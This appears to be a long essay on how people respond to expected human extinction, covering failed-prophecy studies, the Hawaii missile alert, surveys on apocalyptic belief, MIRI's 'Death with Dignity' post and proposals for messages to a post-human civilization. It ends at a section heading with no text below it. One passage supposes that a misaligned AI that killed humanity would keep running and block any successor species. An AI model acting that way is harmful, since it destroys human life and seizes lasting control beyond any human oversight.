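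Distrust of the researchers probably doesn't explain the result, because the Adventists trusted the same people to pay. A wish to impress fellow believers probably doesn't either, because the choices were private. But participants gave up fairly little money by staying loyal to Camping. A person willing to wait for any amount above $5 could expect about $79 if the choice counted. For some participants, the chance that it would count was only 6%, so refusing to wait cost them about $4 on average. For others the chance was 50% and the average cost about $37, yet they refused just as often. The researchers could not offer more, because their ethics board might have considered larger sums coercive. The samples were also small, and about half of those who read the consent form declined to take part.

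The Adventists saw, on average, about a 40% chance that Judgment Day would come within their lifetimes. For someone with forty years to live, that is a chance of about 1.3% a year, or 0.1% a month, which is far too small to affect a choice about the next four weeks. Both groups thought the end was near, but only Camping's followers, who had a date, behaved as though money was about to become worthless. People who fear extinction from AI mostly resemble the Adventists in having no date, so their patience over a month or two is weak evidence of whether they are sincere.

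### When the date passes

Adventists reject date-setting partly because of their own history. William Miller, an American farmer and preacher, calculated that Christ would return between March 1843 and March 1844. When that period passed, many of his followers settled on 22 October 1844. A historian cited by Augenblick and colleagues describes the Millerites as sober people, but they were reportedly ready to make very costly financial decisions as the dates approached. Most left the movement after October. One remaining group concluded that no one should set dates, and it grew into the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has millions of members.

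In 2011, Camping's followers went through the same search for a new date, but faster. Augenblick and colleagues read 1,538 posts on a message board that some of them used. In the days before 21 May, people wrote about hope and said goodbye to one another. Two hours after the Rapture should have begun, the moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that it would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that the calculation had ignored daylight saving time, which gave them another hour. The revisions continued until 23 May, when Camping announced that God's judgment had taken place spiritually. The posts show only how the people who kept writing reacted, since anyone who stopped believing could have left without posting.

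For decades, psychologists relied on a more famous case. Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago, said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers by flying saucer. The psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues joined the group under false pretences. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that the believers had avoided publicity before the date, but that when no flood came they kept their faith and eagerly sought converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs. He argued that people who had given up jobs and reputations for the prophecy could not easily admit it was wrong, and that every new convert would make it seem more likely to be right.

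In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) used the researchers' recently unsealed notes to argue that this account is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months. Martin's chief supporter, the physician Charles Laughead, had published her warnings in a magazine, and the two were planning a book. Festinger and his colleagues also judged similar events differently depending on the date. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her message to a man who had come to sell her a cemetery plot, and they treated this as part of a quiet period. She did much the same with an air force sergeant on 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive when first expected, and they presented it as energetic recruiting.

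The researchers also helped cause what they described. The group revered one of them, Henry Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain it and walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message that became the book's main evidence, in which God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. She might have written it anyway, but because Riecken intervened, the episode cannot show how believers react when left to themselves.

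Kelly is less convincing when he says that belief simply died. He relies partly on an interview in which Martin said she had never really expected the saucers to pick her up physically, and Laughead said that perhaps their spirits had been lifted. Kelly takes these remarks as retreats, but they also look like the kind of reinterpretation Festinger described. Martin's silence about the flood in two dozen later volumes of teachings suggests embarrassment at least as much as disbelief. Still, the group broke up within weeks, and Kelly found no sign that anyone kept preaching the failed prophecy.

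Other cases mostly support him. A Pentecostal group whose apocalypse failed to arrive did not turn to recruiting, a Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses made fewer efforts to win converts after their predicted dates passed. Kelly argues that scholars have overestimated how often such movements survive, because the ones that collapse leave nobody to study. One influential review names five groups as survivors. Kelly found that two had disintegrated immediately, a third had lost much of its membership, and nobody can now establish what became of a fourth.

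### Thirty-eight minutes in Hawaii

Camping's followers and Martin's had chosen their beliefs, and most of their neighbors laughed at them. In Hawaii, by contrast, the warning came from the government and went to the whole population. Shortly after eight in the morning on 13 January 2018, an employee of the state's emergency agency mistakenly sent an alert to phones across the state, warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and telling people to take shelter at once because this was not a drill. The agency took thirty-eight minutes to send a correction to the same phones. Officials had previously told residents that they would have less than half that time before a real missile hit.

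Sociologists who study disasters have found for decades that crowds rarely panic, even though many people expect them to flee blindly and trample others. The 2018 false missile alert in Hawaii frightened people badly, but many of them used the time to call their families and look for somewhere to hide.

Most of these people had a reason to behave sensibly, since a missile aimed at Honolulu would have left survivors, and sheltering behind a concrete wall might have saved their lives. No shelter would help in a sudden human extinction. The alert also lasted only thirty-eight minutes, which was long enough for people to call their children but too short to show whether they would keep going to work if they had a year left.

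## What turns the expectation into prevention or resignation

During the false alert in Hawaii, people looked for shelter because they thought it might save them. Someone who fears that war, engineered disease or AI will end humanity has more time to respond, but no obvious place to hide. Some people with this fear campaign or do research to prevent extinction, while others carry on as before or give up. Their response depends only partly on how likely they think extinction is. It also depends on what they think will cause it and whether they believe anyone can stop it.

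### Ends that people cause and ends that God causes

*End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (Billet, White and colleagues, 2026) divides belief in a coming end into five parts: how close people think the end is, how far they think humans will cause it, how far they think God or another supernatural force will, how much control they feel they have over it, and whether they think it will ultimately be good or bad. Psychologists had previously treated the belief as a single thing, mostly a matter of how soon people expected the end. Billet, White and colleagues developed a questionnaire to measure the five parts through six pilot studies with 2,079 people. They then surveyed 1,409 American adults, who were Catholics, mainline and evangelical Protestants, Jews, Muslims and people with no religion.

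*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9% of respondents in that survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers recruited from six religious groups, so the national share may differ somewhat. The figure also includes people who don't expect human extinction. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some people meant extinction, some meant the collapse or transformation of civilization, perhaps into a utopia, and some meant the destruction of the Earth by something like a comet.

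Each participant then read about one randomly chosen kind of global risk: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe it was and how much of it they would tolerate, and said whether they would support three extreme measures against it: spending 10% of American GDP, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order. People who thought the end was near, or that humans would cause it, saw the risks as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures. People who thought God would cause the end were less willing. UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?* also reports that those who felt some personal control over the end were more willing to accept drastic intervention.

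Believers who think God has fixed the end will think they cannot prevent it, and may not want to if they expect something better to follow. Surprisingly, though, people who expected the end to come soon wanted more done about global risks. Economists have argued that a higher risk of extinction lowers the incentive to prevent it, but these believers still cared about the future. But people can agree in a survey that the country should spend 10% of its GDP on these risks without giving up anything, so the result is weak evidence of what they would sacrifice themselves.

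People who expected the end to be a good thing also supported extreme measures, and the researchers could not explain why. *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans* (Petrova, 2026) reports that religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not account for this support. The choice of measures may be part of the explanation, since someone who looks forward to a new order might want to overthrow the present one whether or not that reduced any risk. Of the three measures, only the spending is clearly a form of prevention, which is also a reason for caution about the main result.

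Many people believe in both kinds of cause. StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that most participants in every religious group thought humans would play a part in humanity's fate, and that Muslims scored highest on average on all five dimensions. So the same person may hold one belief that favors prevention and another that discourages it. This may explain the mixed results that *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* notes in research on religious prophecy and attitudes to climate change. Some of the young evangelicals in that research saw the apocalypse as a chance for renewal.

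These are all correlations. Billet and colleagues controlled for neuroticism and political conservatism, but some other trait could make people both expect the end and want drastic action. Beliefs about the end accounted for roughly 15% of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were, which is a lot for a psychological survey but leaves most of it unexplained. *The relationship between lay beliefs about the world and pandemic-related beliefs* reports that general beliefs about the world correlated with people's intentions to protect themselves in a pandemic across six studies, but experiments designed to shift those beliefs did not change the intentions. Either the beliefs did not cause the intentions, or the short experiments were too weak to change the beliefs.

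### Nihilism, fundamentalism and activism

In early 2013, Randle and Eckersley surveyed 2,073 people in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia for *Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (2015). They found that 24% put the chance that humans would be "wiped out" within a hundred years at 50% or more. The share ranged from 19% in Britain to 30% in the United States.

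Eckersley had distinguished three responses to such fears. Nihilism is a loss of belief in any social or moral order, fundamentalism is a retreat into certainty, and activism is an effort to change things, sustained by hope. Participants saw a strong and a weak statement of each response and could agree with as many as they liked. The table shows agreement among people who put the chance of extinction below 50% and among those who put it at 50% or more.

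| Statement, in brief | Below 50% | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| The future looks grim, so we must look after ourselves and those we love (strong nihilism) | 44% | 60% |
| We should enjoy life now and not worry about the world's future (weak nihilism) | 32% | 38% |
| The world faces a final conflict between good and evil (strong fundamentalism) | 29% | 58% |
| Solving global problems requires a return to traditional religion (weak fundamentalism) | 31% | 47% |
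| A better future requires a new worldview and way of life (strong activism) | 78% | 77% |
| Hope lies in a growing global movement for a better world (weak activism) | 69% | 65% |

The pessimists agreed more with nihilism and fundamentalism, but no more with activism. The wording of the statements explains some of this pattern, which makes it weaker evidence that expecting extinction leads people to withdraw. The strong nihilist statement begins with the premise that the future looks grim, which anyone who expects extinction is likely to accept. Without that premise, the gap shrinks from sixteen points to six. The activist statements are so undemanding that most people agree with them whatever they expect, and agreeing with either one doesn't commit anyone to doing anything. At least 37% of the pessimists must have agreed with both strong nihilism and strong activism, so they evidently did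 not see the two as alternatives.

The biggest gap is in fundamentalism. Many of the pessimists may have expected a religious end, but Randle and Eckersley did not ask what would cause it. If Billet and colleagues are right, the survey mixed people who want to stop a human-made disaster with people who are waiting for a divine one, and their attitudes to activism could have canceled each other out.

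Belief in an immortal soul may also make the end easier to accept. *It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) reports five studies. In the first two, firm believers in a soul were less resistant than other people to an article predicting the end of humanity. In the other three, thoughts of symbolic immortality (living on through descendants or work, for example) made believers more resistant to scientific evidence for such an end. This fits Samuel Scheffler's decision to leave believers in a personal afterlife out of his argument, since a soul could outlast humanity, while symbolic immortality depends on there being future people.

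Symbolic immortality would not necessarily make believers do more to prevent extinction. They have no reason to protect humanity if they reject the evidence that it is in danger, and a person who calmly accepts that evidence may still act on it.

### How bad people think extinction would be

Indifference may not explain why some people do little to prevent human extinction. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* found that 78% of an American sample of 183 called extinction bad. Participants also rated how strongly they felt that it needed to be prevented, and the average was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

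However, most people do not think human extinction is much worse than a slightly smaller catastrophe. Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to everyone was the greater loss, because it would end human history, but he predicted that most people would disagree. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* tested this prediction by asking people to compare no catastrophe, one that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. The table shows the share who thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. It includes only those who ranked the three outcomes in that order from best to worst.

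| Version of the question | British sample | American sample |
|---|---|---|
| No further prompt | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| The catastrophe makes people infertile but kills nobody | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder of the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants would have a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

The researchers conclude that people think first of the victims. That would explain Parfit's prediction, because the first step kills four times as many people as the second. When the scenario involved no deaths, about twice as many British participants judged extinction uniquely bad, though the rise among Americans could have been chance. A short reminder of the long-term consequences had a clear effect in both countries. Schubert, summarizing *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, therefore calls these opinions relatively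 unstable and suspects that many people had not thought much about the question before.

People who work to reduce existential risk, unlike the public, consistently judged extinction to be uniquely bad. This disagreement probably matters less for prevention than it seems. Someone who counts only deaths still has an enormous reason to prevent a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people. But they would be about as keen to prevent one that would kill six billion, and might see no need to build a refuge for a few thousand survivors.

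### Why it ranks below health care

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, looked at why people who think extinction is bad do not make preventing it their first concern. When asked about extinction on its own, 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's highest priority. The typical participant thought the world should spend 11% of its income on this and guessed that it was spending 2%. But when another 251 Americans ranked eight social aims, preventing extinction came sixth on average, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transportation and car crashes. So when a poll finds that most people call preventing extinction a top priority, it matters whether they were asked to compare it with other aims.

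Participants thought extinction was a real possibility. The median American estimate for this century was 5%, and the median among 143 people in China was 15%. When asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the highest priority, Americans gave a median of 30% and Chinese participants 40%. These thresholds are very high, since even a 5% chance of losing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, without counting anyone born later.

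Coleman and colleagues tried to lower the probability of extinction at which people would make preventing it the top priority. They first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be for preventing that to become the top priority. These participants then set a lower threshold for extinction, with a median of 9.5% rather than 20%, but still gave preventing it no more priority over health care and the other aims. In another experiment, participants spent ten to fifteen minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Their priorities did not change either, and their median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among those without the training.

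The researchers suggest that people's priorities do not follow from their estimates, which seems right, and that those priorities are fairly fixed, which is doubtful. On a scale from −3 (strongly favoring present social problems) to +3 (strongly favoring extinction risks), the untrained group in the second experiment averaged −0.68. The comparison group in the first, which had answered slightly different questions two months earlier, averaged +0.54. Something moved people's priorities across the neutral point, but it was apparently not their estimates.

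Another possible explanation is that people give priority to suffering that is happening now. They may also doubt that they can do anything useful. Of the 185 Americans, 92% thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. But when participants rated who could meaningfully reduce it, on a scale from 1 to 7, they gave governments an average of 5.8, companies 4.9, social movements 4.0 and ordinary citizens only 3.0.

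### When fear leads to action

Psychologists who study frightening health messages have a theory about this combination of beliefs. In Kim Witte's 1992 version, a person who hears a warning first judges how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor, she ignores the message. If it frightens her, she asks whether the recommended action would work and whether she could carry it out. If she answers yes to both, she deals with the danger, for instance by giving up smoking. If not, she deals with her fear instead, by avoiding the subject or deciding the warning is exaggerated.

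The evidence only partly supports the theory. In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of 127 papers and found that frightening messages generally persuaded people, and did so more when they included something effective to do. They found no kind of audience or message for which fear reliably backfired. A warning without a remedy is therefore probably weak rather than harmful. However, most of these papers concerned steps people can take to protect themselves, such as getting vaccinated, and individuals have no comparable way to protect themselves from human extinction.

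The theory predicts that many people will fear AI but few will act, which is roughly what pollsters find. In an October 2025 survey of 1,770 American adults, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Of those who had used chatbots, 85% found them at least somewhat helpful. The 53% figure probably overstates how worried people are, because "somewhat likely" with no date attached is a much weaker claim than a 50% chance this century. People who fear AI can also use chatbots without hypocrisy, since one customer's refusal would make almost no difference to the danger and they can still vote for someone who promises to regulate AI.

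Some critics fear that warnings of extinction also do harm by drawing attention away from problems AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments that tested this with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines and opening paragraphs about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing.

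The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms. In the first experiment, they made people think AI more capable of causing immediate harm. In the second, readers rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result just short of statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. This drop did not appear in the third experiment, which was the largest. Whatever they had read, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than catastrophe.

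This is good evidence that reading a few headlines about one threat does not make people worry less about another. One threat could still displace another in parliamentary committees and on newspaper front pages, where time and space are limited. The experiment also varied the threat but not what readers could do about it, so it tests only half of the theory of fear messages.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public engagement. They blame people's reluctance to think about death, their difficulty imagining exponential growth, and warnings that don't relate to their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health, which raise more concern. However, concern about jobs may produce support for retraining schemes, which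 would do nothing to prevent extinction, so campaigners who want people to act on that danger eventually have to mention it.

### Death with dignity

Some people believe in the threat but think that almost nothing will prevent it. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, announced on April Fools' Day 2022 that his Machine Intelligence Research Institute was adopting a strategy of "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not work out in time how to make superintelligence safe, or even try very hard. Since survival was out of reach, he argued, people should help humanity die with slightly more dignity. According to a comment he endorsed, the post was serious except for its title and a closing answer that treated it all as a joke.

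By dignity he meant improving the odds of survival, however bad they were. If an effort raises the chance of survival from $p$ to $q$, the dignity it earns is

$$\log_2\frac{q/(1-q)}{p/(1-p)}.$$

If each doubling of the odds of survival counts as one unit of progress, raising the chance of survival from 0.1% to 0.2% counts about as much as raising it from 50% to 67%. A researcher who is nearly sure that humanity will die can therefore still see her work as progress.

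*MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* argues that people who care about survival but see no decent chance of securing it often do nothing, even when some action would improve the odds. They may lie in bed depressed, or spend a technology salary on short-term pleasures. Changing that tendency is hard, so the "Death with Dignity" proposal replaces the goal of survival with one that a person can achieve. In terms of the theory of fear messages, this leaves the threat unchanged but restores people's sense that their actions matter.

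The dignity scale works better as encouragement than as something to maximize. Suppose the chance of survival is 0.1%, and a safe project would certainly double it. A risky project has a 10% chance of raising it to 5% and otherwise does nothing. The safe project earns one unit of dignity, and the risky one earns about 0.6 on average. But the risky project gives humanity a 0.59% chance of surviving, almost three times the 0.2% from the safe one, so someone who wants humanity to survive should choose the risky project.

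A more common objection is that the phrase spreads despair. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* accepts, for the sake of argument, that humanity is very likely doomed and that people should maximize the odds of survival. But the writer finds Yudkowsky's framing depressing and expects to be less effective under it, while acknowledging that not everyone's mind works the same way. The alternative, playing to your outs, comes from card games, in which a player who is behind plays as though they will draw an out, a card that would still win a losing hand.

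Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this in the post. He imagines someone asking whether dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, and calls the idea ridiculous because giving up would not improve the odds. He also refuses to comfort people by telling them that things are fine. His reply addresses the charge that he was recommending resignation, but not the worry that readers would lose heart anyway. One reader wrote that the post had brought them to tears, but that other people seemed to cope well. Such reactions do not show whether the post led more people to give up or to keep working.

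He also warned that playing to one's outs could encourage people with a clever plan to assume it will work, on the grounds that everyone will die anyway if it fails. They seldom stop at one such assumption. A plan that depends on five independent pieces of luck, each with a 20% chance, will succeed about once in 3,000 tries, and its author may have overlooked a duller plan with better odds. A careful card player avoids this mistake by counting the outs, so following either slogan can lead to the same choice.

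According to *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (Harlan, 2024), the institute had become more pessimistic that anyone would make superintelligence safe in time, but relatively more hopeful about an international agreement to halt its development. Rather than resign itself to failure, it made public communication and policy its top priority, ahead of the technical research it had pursued for years.

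## Messages and archives for a later civilization

A disaster that killed every human might spare many other animals, and one of their lineages might evolve intelligence and build a civilization hundreds of millions of years later. In *Sending a message to the future*, Paul Christiano (2018) proposed leaving that civilization a message to help it avoid humanity's fate. He roughly estimated that a program costing about $10 million could make human extinction about 1/300 less bad, provided that AI was not the cause.

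That exception is large because a misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably still be running afterward, and it might never let another species take over the planet. A message would therefore do little about the danger that Christiano and many of his colleagues fear most.

### What the estimate depends on

The value of a message is the product of several uncertain numbers. As a share of what extinction would destroy, it is roughly

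$$s \times e \times f \times g \times v.$$

Here $s$ is the chance that fairly large animals survive whatever kills humanity, $e$ is the chance that their descendants build a civilization, and $f$ is the chance that this civilization finds and understands the message in time. Reading the message raises the civilization's chance of a lasting future by $g$, and $v$ is how good that future would be compared with the one humanity lost.

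*Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019) is an interview that covers most of these factors. Wiblin recalls an expected gain of one percentage point in the later civilization's odds of survival. To reach 1/300, the other four factors would then have to multiply to one third. But Christiano's engineering target was a 25% chance or better that anyone finds the message. At 25%, a one-point gain for those who read it would come to at most 1/400, even if everything else were certain. So either the one point already allows for the chance that nobody finds the message, or reading it has to raise the odds by more than one point.

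How much more depends on the other factors. Suppose that large animals survive half of the disasters that kill humanity, that a civilization follows in 60% of those cases, that it has a 25% chance of finding the message, and that its future would be as good as ours. The message would then have to raise the civilization's chance of lasting success by about 4.4 percentage points to be worth 1/300.

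Christiano is fairly confident about $e$. He thinks that if lizard-sized animals survived, their descendants would more likely than not reach space eventually, but that if only plants survived, there might not be enough time. *Surviving Global Risks Through the Preservation of Humanity’s Data on the Moon* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) cites an estimate that complex life has about 600 million years left on Earth, roughly as long as it has existed so far. But our own case is weak evidence of how often a species would build a civilization again, because it is the only case we know of and anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it happened.

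He is much less confident about $s$. In the interview, he says that if humans died out now, most of the Earth's ecosystem would probably die with them, though an engineered disease might kill people and spare other species. If large animals survived only a tenth of such disasters, the value in the example above would fall from 1/300 to 1/1,500.

The value of $v$ is a moral question. Christiano would prefer humans to shape the future, but he would be happy for the lizards to do it if the alternative was nobody. Someone who thinks that only human culture matters would set $v$ much lower. On a person-affecting view, the message's only value is the comfort it gives people now, because no one alive today would be there to benefit later. High values of $s$ and $e$ also make extinction less bad, since a later civilization might do well without help.

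The estimate depends most on $g$, for which there is no evidence. The value of $g$ could even be negative if the message did more to speed up dangerous inventions than to make its readers careful.

### What one would tell people in 1700

Wiblin and Christiano approach this problem by asking what they would tell people in 1600 or 1700 if they could send back as much text as they liked. They might pass on hard lessons from history, everything known about sustaining international cooperation, and research questions that people took up too late. Wiblin would leave out instructions for building nuclear weapons but include the theory of how two countries that have them can deter each other. They could also include technologies that have done more good than harm, such as a very good windmill. Christiano would add a warning about AI, so that some people would start working on the problem long before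 they would otherwise have noticed it.

He expects such a message to have a huge effect on technology and considers its effect on institutions more speculative. Pictures can explain a steam engine more easily than a constitution or a philosophical argument. Readers might therefore learn the engineering but miss the advice, and so reach the dangerous inventions sooner without having become any wiser.

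Leaving out weapons only partly solves this. Explaining nuclear deterrence means revealing that a single bomb can destroy a city. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest a pictogram warning readers never to experiment with new viruses, but it would also show a would-be attacker which experiments to try. Such a warning does the least harm when its readers are about to make the discovery anyway, but then they also have the least time to act on the warning. Christiano wants every copy of the message to give the locations of the others, but the first government to find one could then quietly collect them all.

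The people of 1700 might also have ignored the advice. Hundreds of stones along the northeastern coast of Japan mark past tsunamis, and some warn people not to build any lower. People mostly ignore them, according to Scientific American's *How to send a message to future civilizations*, even though the warnings are in their own language and came from their own ancestors. The tsunami of 2011 killed more than 18,000 people on that coast.

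A later civilization would not know any human language. A team at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States faced an easier version of this problem in the early 1990s, when it designed warnings for nuclear waste sites. It proposed frightening faces and a message that the site was "not a place of honor". Wiblin thinks this would only make people curious enough to dig. Christiano replies that a sign is a poor comparison, because readers of his message would have a huge amount of text written to help them understand it, and deciphering it would become their most important academic project. He imagines a lexicon of 10,000 concepts, each with a hundred pictures, a hundred sentences and a hundred attempted definitions.

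That lexicon would not fit in the 100 megabytes he had planned for. Its million sentences, at a hundred characters each, would fill that space by themselves, and its million pictures would need perhaps a hundred times as much. Storage is cheap enough that this is a minor problem, but the lexicon's size suggests that much of the message would have to be a language course.

### Why finding it is harder than preserving it

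Christiano's follow-up post, *Could we send a message to the distant future?*, sets out the engineering problem. He wants to store 100 megabytes for 500 million years at a cost of $10 million to $100 million, with at least a 25% chance that a society as advanced as humanity in 1900 finds the message. Such a society would not yet have nuclear weapons or computers, so it would still have time to act on the advice.

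His plan, which Jess Riedel helped to refine, calls for about 100 expensive payloads that hold the full message and 10,000 to 100,000 cheap maps that show where the payloads are. Each payload would also contain detailed maps to all the others, so finding one map could lead to every payload.

Making many maps greatly improves the odds that someone finds at least one, if the maps succeed or fail independently. With 100,000 maps, the chance is 25% even if each map has only about a 1-in-350,000 chance of being found. With 10,000 maps, the same 25% requires about a 1-in-35,000 chance for each. But more copies don't help if all the maps share a flaw, such as a material that dissolves or a shape that everyone mistakes for an ordinary stone.

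Preserving the information seems feasible. Turchin and Denkenberger point out that imprints of early insects have lasted hundreds of millions of years in rock. Humans will probably leave fossils too. They far outnumber most other large mammals, which improves the odds that some of them will fossilize, according to a University of Maryland lecture on the traces people will leave in rock.

Most things on the Earth's surface disappear. In Scientific American's *Can a Time Capsule Outlast Geology?*, the geologist Steve Holland says that 10 to 15 kilometers of rock have eroded from above the site of his office in Georgia. An object lasts much longer if sediment buries it in a basin where the crust is sinking, but such basins make up only 16% of the land. The deep ocean floor is a worse place to leave an object, because plate movements carry the floor down into the Earth's interior, and half of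 it is less than 85 million years old.

Holland thinks that a capsule sealed in a mile-deep hole in a stable part of a continent would almost certainly survive, but that nobody would ever find it. Someone could come across it by chance only if the rock rose again and eroded just enough to expose the capsule while people were looking, and before erosion destroyed it.

Suppose each map survives burial and then lies exposed for 1,000 years at a random time during the 500 million years, and that a society spends 1,000 years exploring its planet. Each map has about a one-in-250,000 chance of being exposed during that exploration. With 100,000 maps, there is about a 33% chance that at least one is exposed then, which meets Christiano's target. But if the society notices only one exposed map in ten, the chance that it finds any drops to 4%.

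Maps of the Earth also go out of date as the continents move. Geologists can project that movement only roughly, and only about 250 million years ahead, half of Christiano's period. By then, most of the land may have joined into a single continent where temperatures reach 50 or 60°C for months, so explorers might avoid large parts of it. Christiano hopes that objects buried near one another would keep their relative positions, so that local maps would still work.

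Zircon may be the best material for a message to a later civilization, since some surviving grains are almost as old as the Earth. Hannah Sophia Davies, who studies plate movements, suggests etching it with a laser and giving it an unnatural mix of isotopes to show that someone made it. Finders could then recognize a piece even after a river had carried it far from its original site. This method would work better for a simple sign that humans had existed than for a long message.

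### Old rock, magnetic markers and high orbits

The most stable parts of the continents, called cratons, contain rocks three to four billion years old. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest hiding data there in nuclear waste repositories, such as Onkalo in Finland, which lies 420 meters down in granite. Adding a message would cost little because the tunnels already exist, and the waste might help a later civilization find it. In Gabon, scientists recognized the remains of a natural nuclear reactor from its unusual isotopes about two billion years after it had run. But Onkalo's builders designed it to last only 100,000 years. A society like that of 1900 would also lack the instruments to detect old tunnels from the surface, so the site would probably suit a more advanced reader.

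Jan Kulveit proposed the Kursk Magnetic Anomaly in Russia as a site for a message. This huge iron deposit disturbs the Earth's magnetic field strongly enough that people detected it in 1773. It lies on a craton, so it may stay in one piece, and later miners would have a practical reason to dig there. The sender could bury the message in a deep mine and place markers where the anomaly is strongest.

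But the area is full of magnetic rock, so another magnet would hardly stand out. A marker would need an obviously artificial pattern, and prospectors take measurements too far apart to notice a small pattern. Ice sheets might also scrape the surface away or cover it. Humans are already mining the ore that would attract later miners, though they may not exhaust so large a deposit. Christiano told Wiblin that this was probably the leading proposal so far, but that he had spent only some hours on it, as with the rest of the project.

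A satellite in a high enough orbit avoids erosion by wind and water. In 1976, NASA launched the satellite LAGEOS, which carries a plaque designed by the astronomer Carl Sagan and should stay in orbit for about 8.4 million years. Satellites above the ring used for communications could last much longer, but tiny meteorites wear away exposed surfaces. A commenter on Christiano's post estimated that a lead ball thick enough to survive them would weigh about 350 tons. Launching it would cost $3.5 billion at the prices the commenter assumed. Another commenter thought that newer rockets would be far cheaper, but even a tenth of that cost is several times Christiano's maximum budget.

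People in 1900 could have seen a bright satellite through a telescope, but they could not have gone up to read a message on it. A message on the Moon would also be out of reach until a civilization developed spaceflight. Humans first landed there in 1969, twenty-four years after the first nuclear explosion, so any advice left there about nuclear weapons would have come too late to prevent their invention.

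### Turchin and Denkenberger's archive on the Moon

Turchin and Denkenberger nevertheless consider the Moon the best place, because its surface changes so slowly. They want to help a later civilization survive but, unlike Christiano, they also want it to recreate humans.

They think a new technological civilization is most likely to appear in one of two periods. The first is around 10,000 years from now, if some people survive the disaster and rebuild, in which case humanity would have collapsed rather than gone extinct. The second is around 100 million years from now, if intelligence evolves in a quite different line of animals. A date in between is less likely, because the disaster would have to kill all humans but spare the great apes, which are vulnerable to many of the same dangers. They would store archives for the first period in underground vaults on Earth and archives for the second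 on the Moon.

Tiny meteorites wear away at least 0.2 to 0.4 millimeters of the lunar surface every million years, and perhaps one millimeter, which would add up to about ten centimeters in 100 million years. Larger meteorites are a more serious threat. Turchin and Denkenberger calculate that a one-kilogram meteorite hits any ten-meter square about once in 25 million years, with the energy of about 100 kilograms of TNT. Debris from nearby hits would probably destroy a lander on the surface within about ten million years. Turchin and Denkenberger therefore want the data buried at least a meter or two deep.

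Digital records could go almost anywhere on the Moon at that depth. Tissue is harder to store because it must stay below −196°C, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. At that temperature, chemical decay is so slow that 100 million years would do less damage than a minute at body temperature. Only craters in permanent shadow near the poles are cold enough. Turchin and Denkenberger favor Shackleton, a crater at the south pole that is about three billion years old and might attract explorers looking for ice. But they give its temperature as about −184°C, which is too warm by their own standard. Hermite, near the north pole, is much colder. Even there, the tissue's own radioactive potassium would slowly damage it, so they have little hope that embryos would remain viable. Anyone who found the tissue would have to work from the remains and from digital copies of human DNA.

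They consider the marker the most important part of the plan, because an archive in a dark crater is useless if nobody looks there. They propose using craters or trenches to draw a clearly artificial figure on the Moon, with the archive at its center. A polar crater is hard to see from Earth, so a second figure near the lunar equator would point to it. That figure could also carry a short, urgent warning for readers who had telescopes but no rockets.

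An arrow of craters on the Moon, large enough to see from Earth, would be very expensive to make. It would need at least ten craters, each about 500 meters across to be visible through a telescope of the kind available around 1900. Digging each one would take a nuclear weapon or a projectile weighing thousands of tons. Craters five to ten meters wide are much easier to make, but astronomers could not see them from Earth. Turchin and Denkenberger list cheaper methods, including stone walls that cast long shadows and sheets of reflective foil, but most of these would also be hard to see without spaceflight, so an archive marked this way would mostly reach civilizations that already had it.

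They also want a recorder on the Moon that would receive about 100 kilobytes of news from Earth every day. If the transmissions stopped, the recorder would drop its disk into a hole and cover it. Humanity may not know what is killing it until the last few days, so a message written in advance could warn about the wrong danger.

### Why the finders would bring humans back

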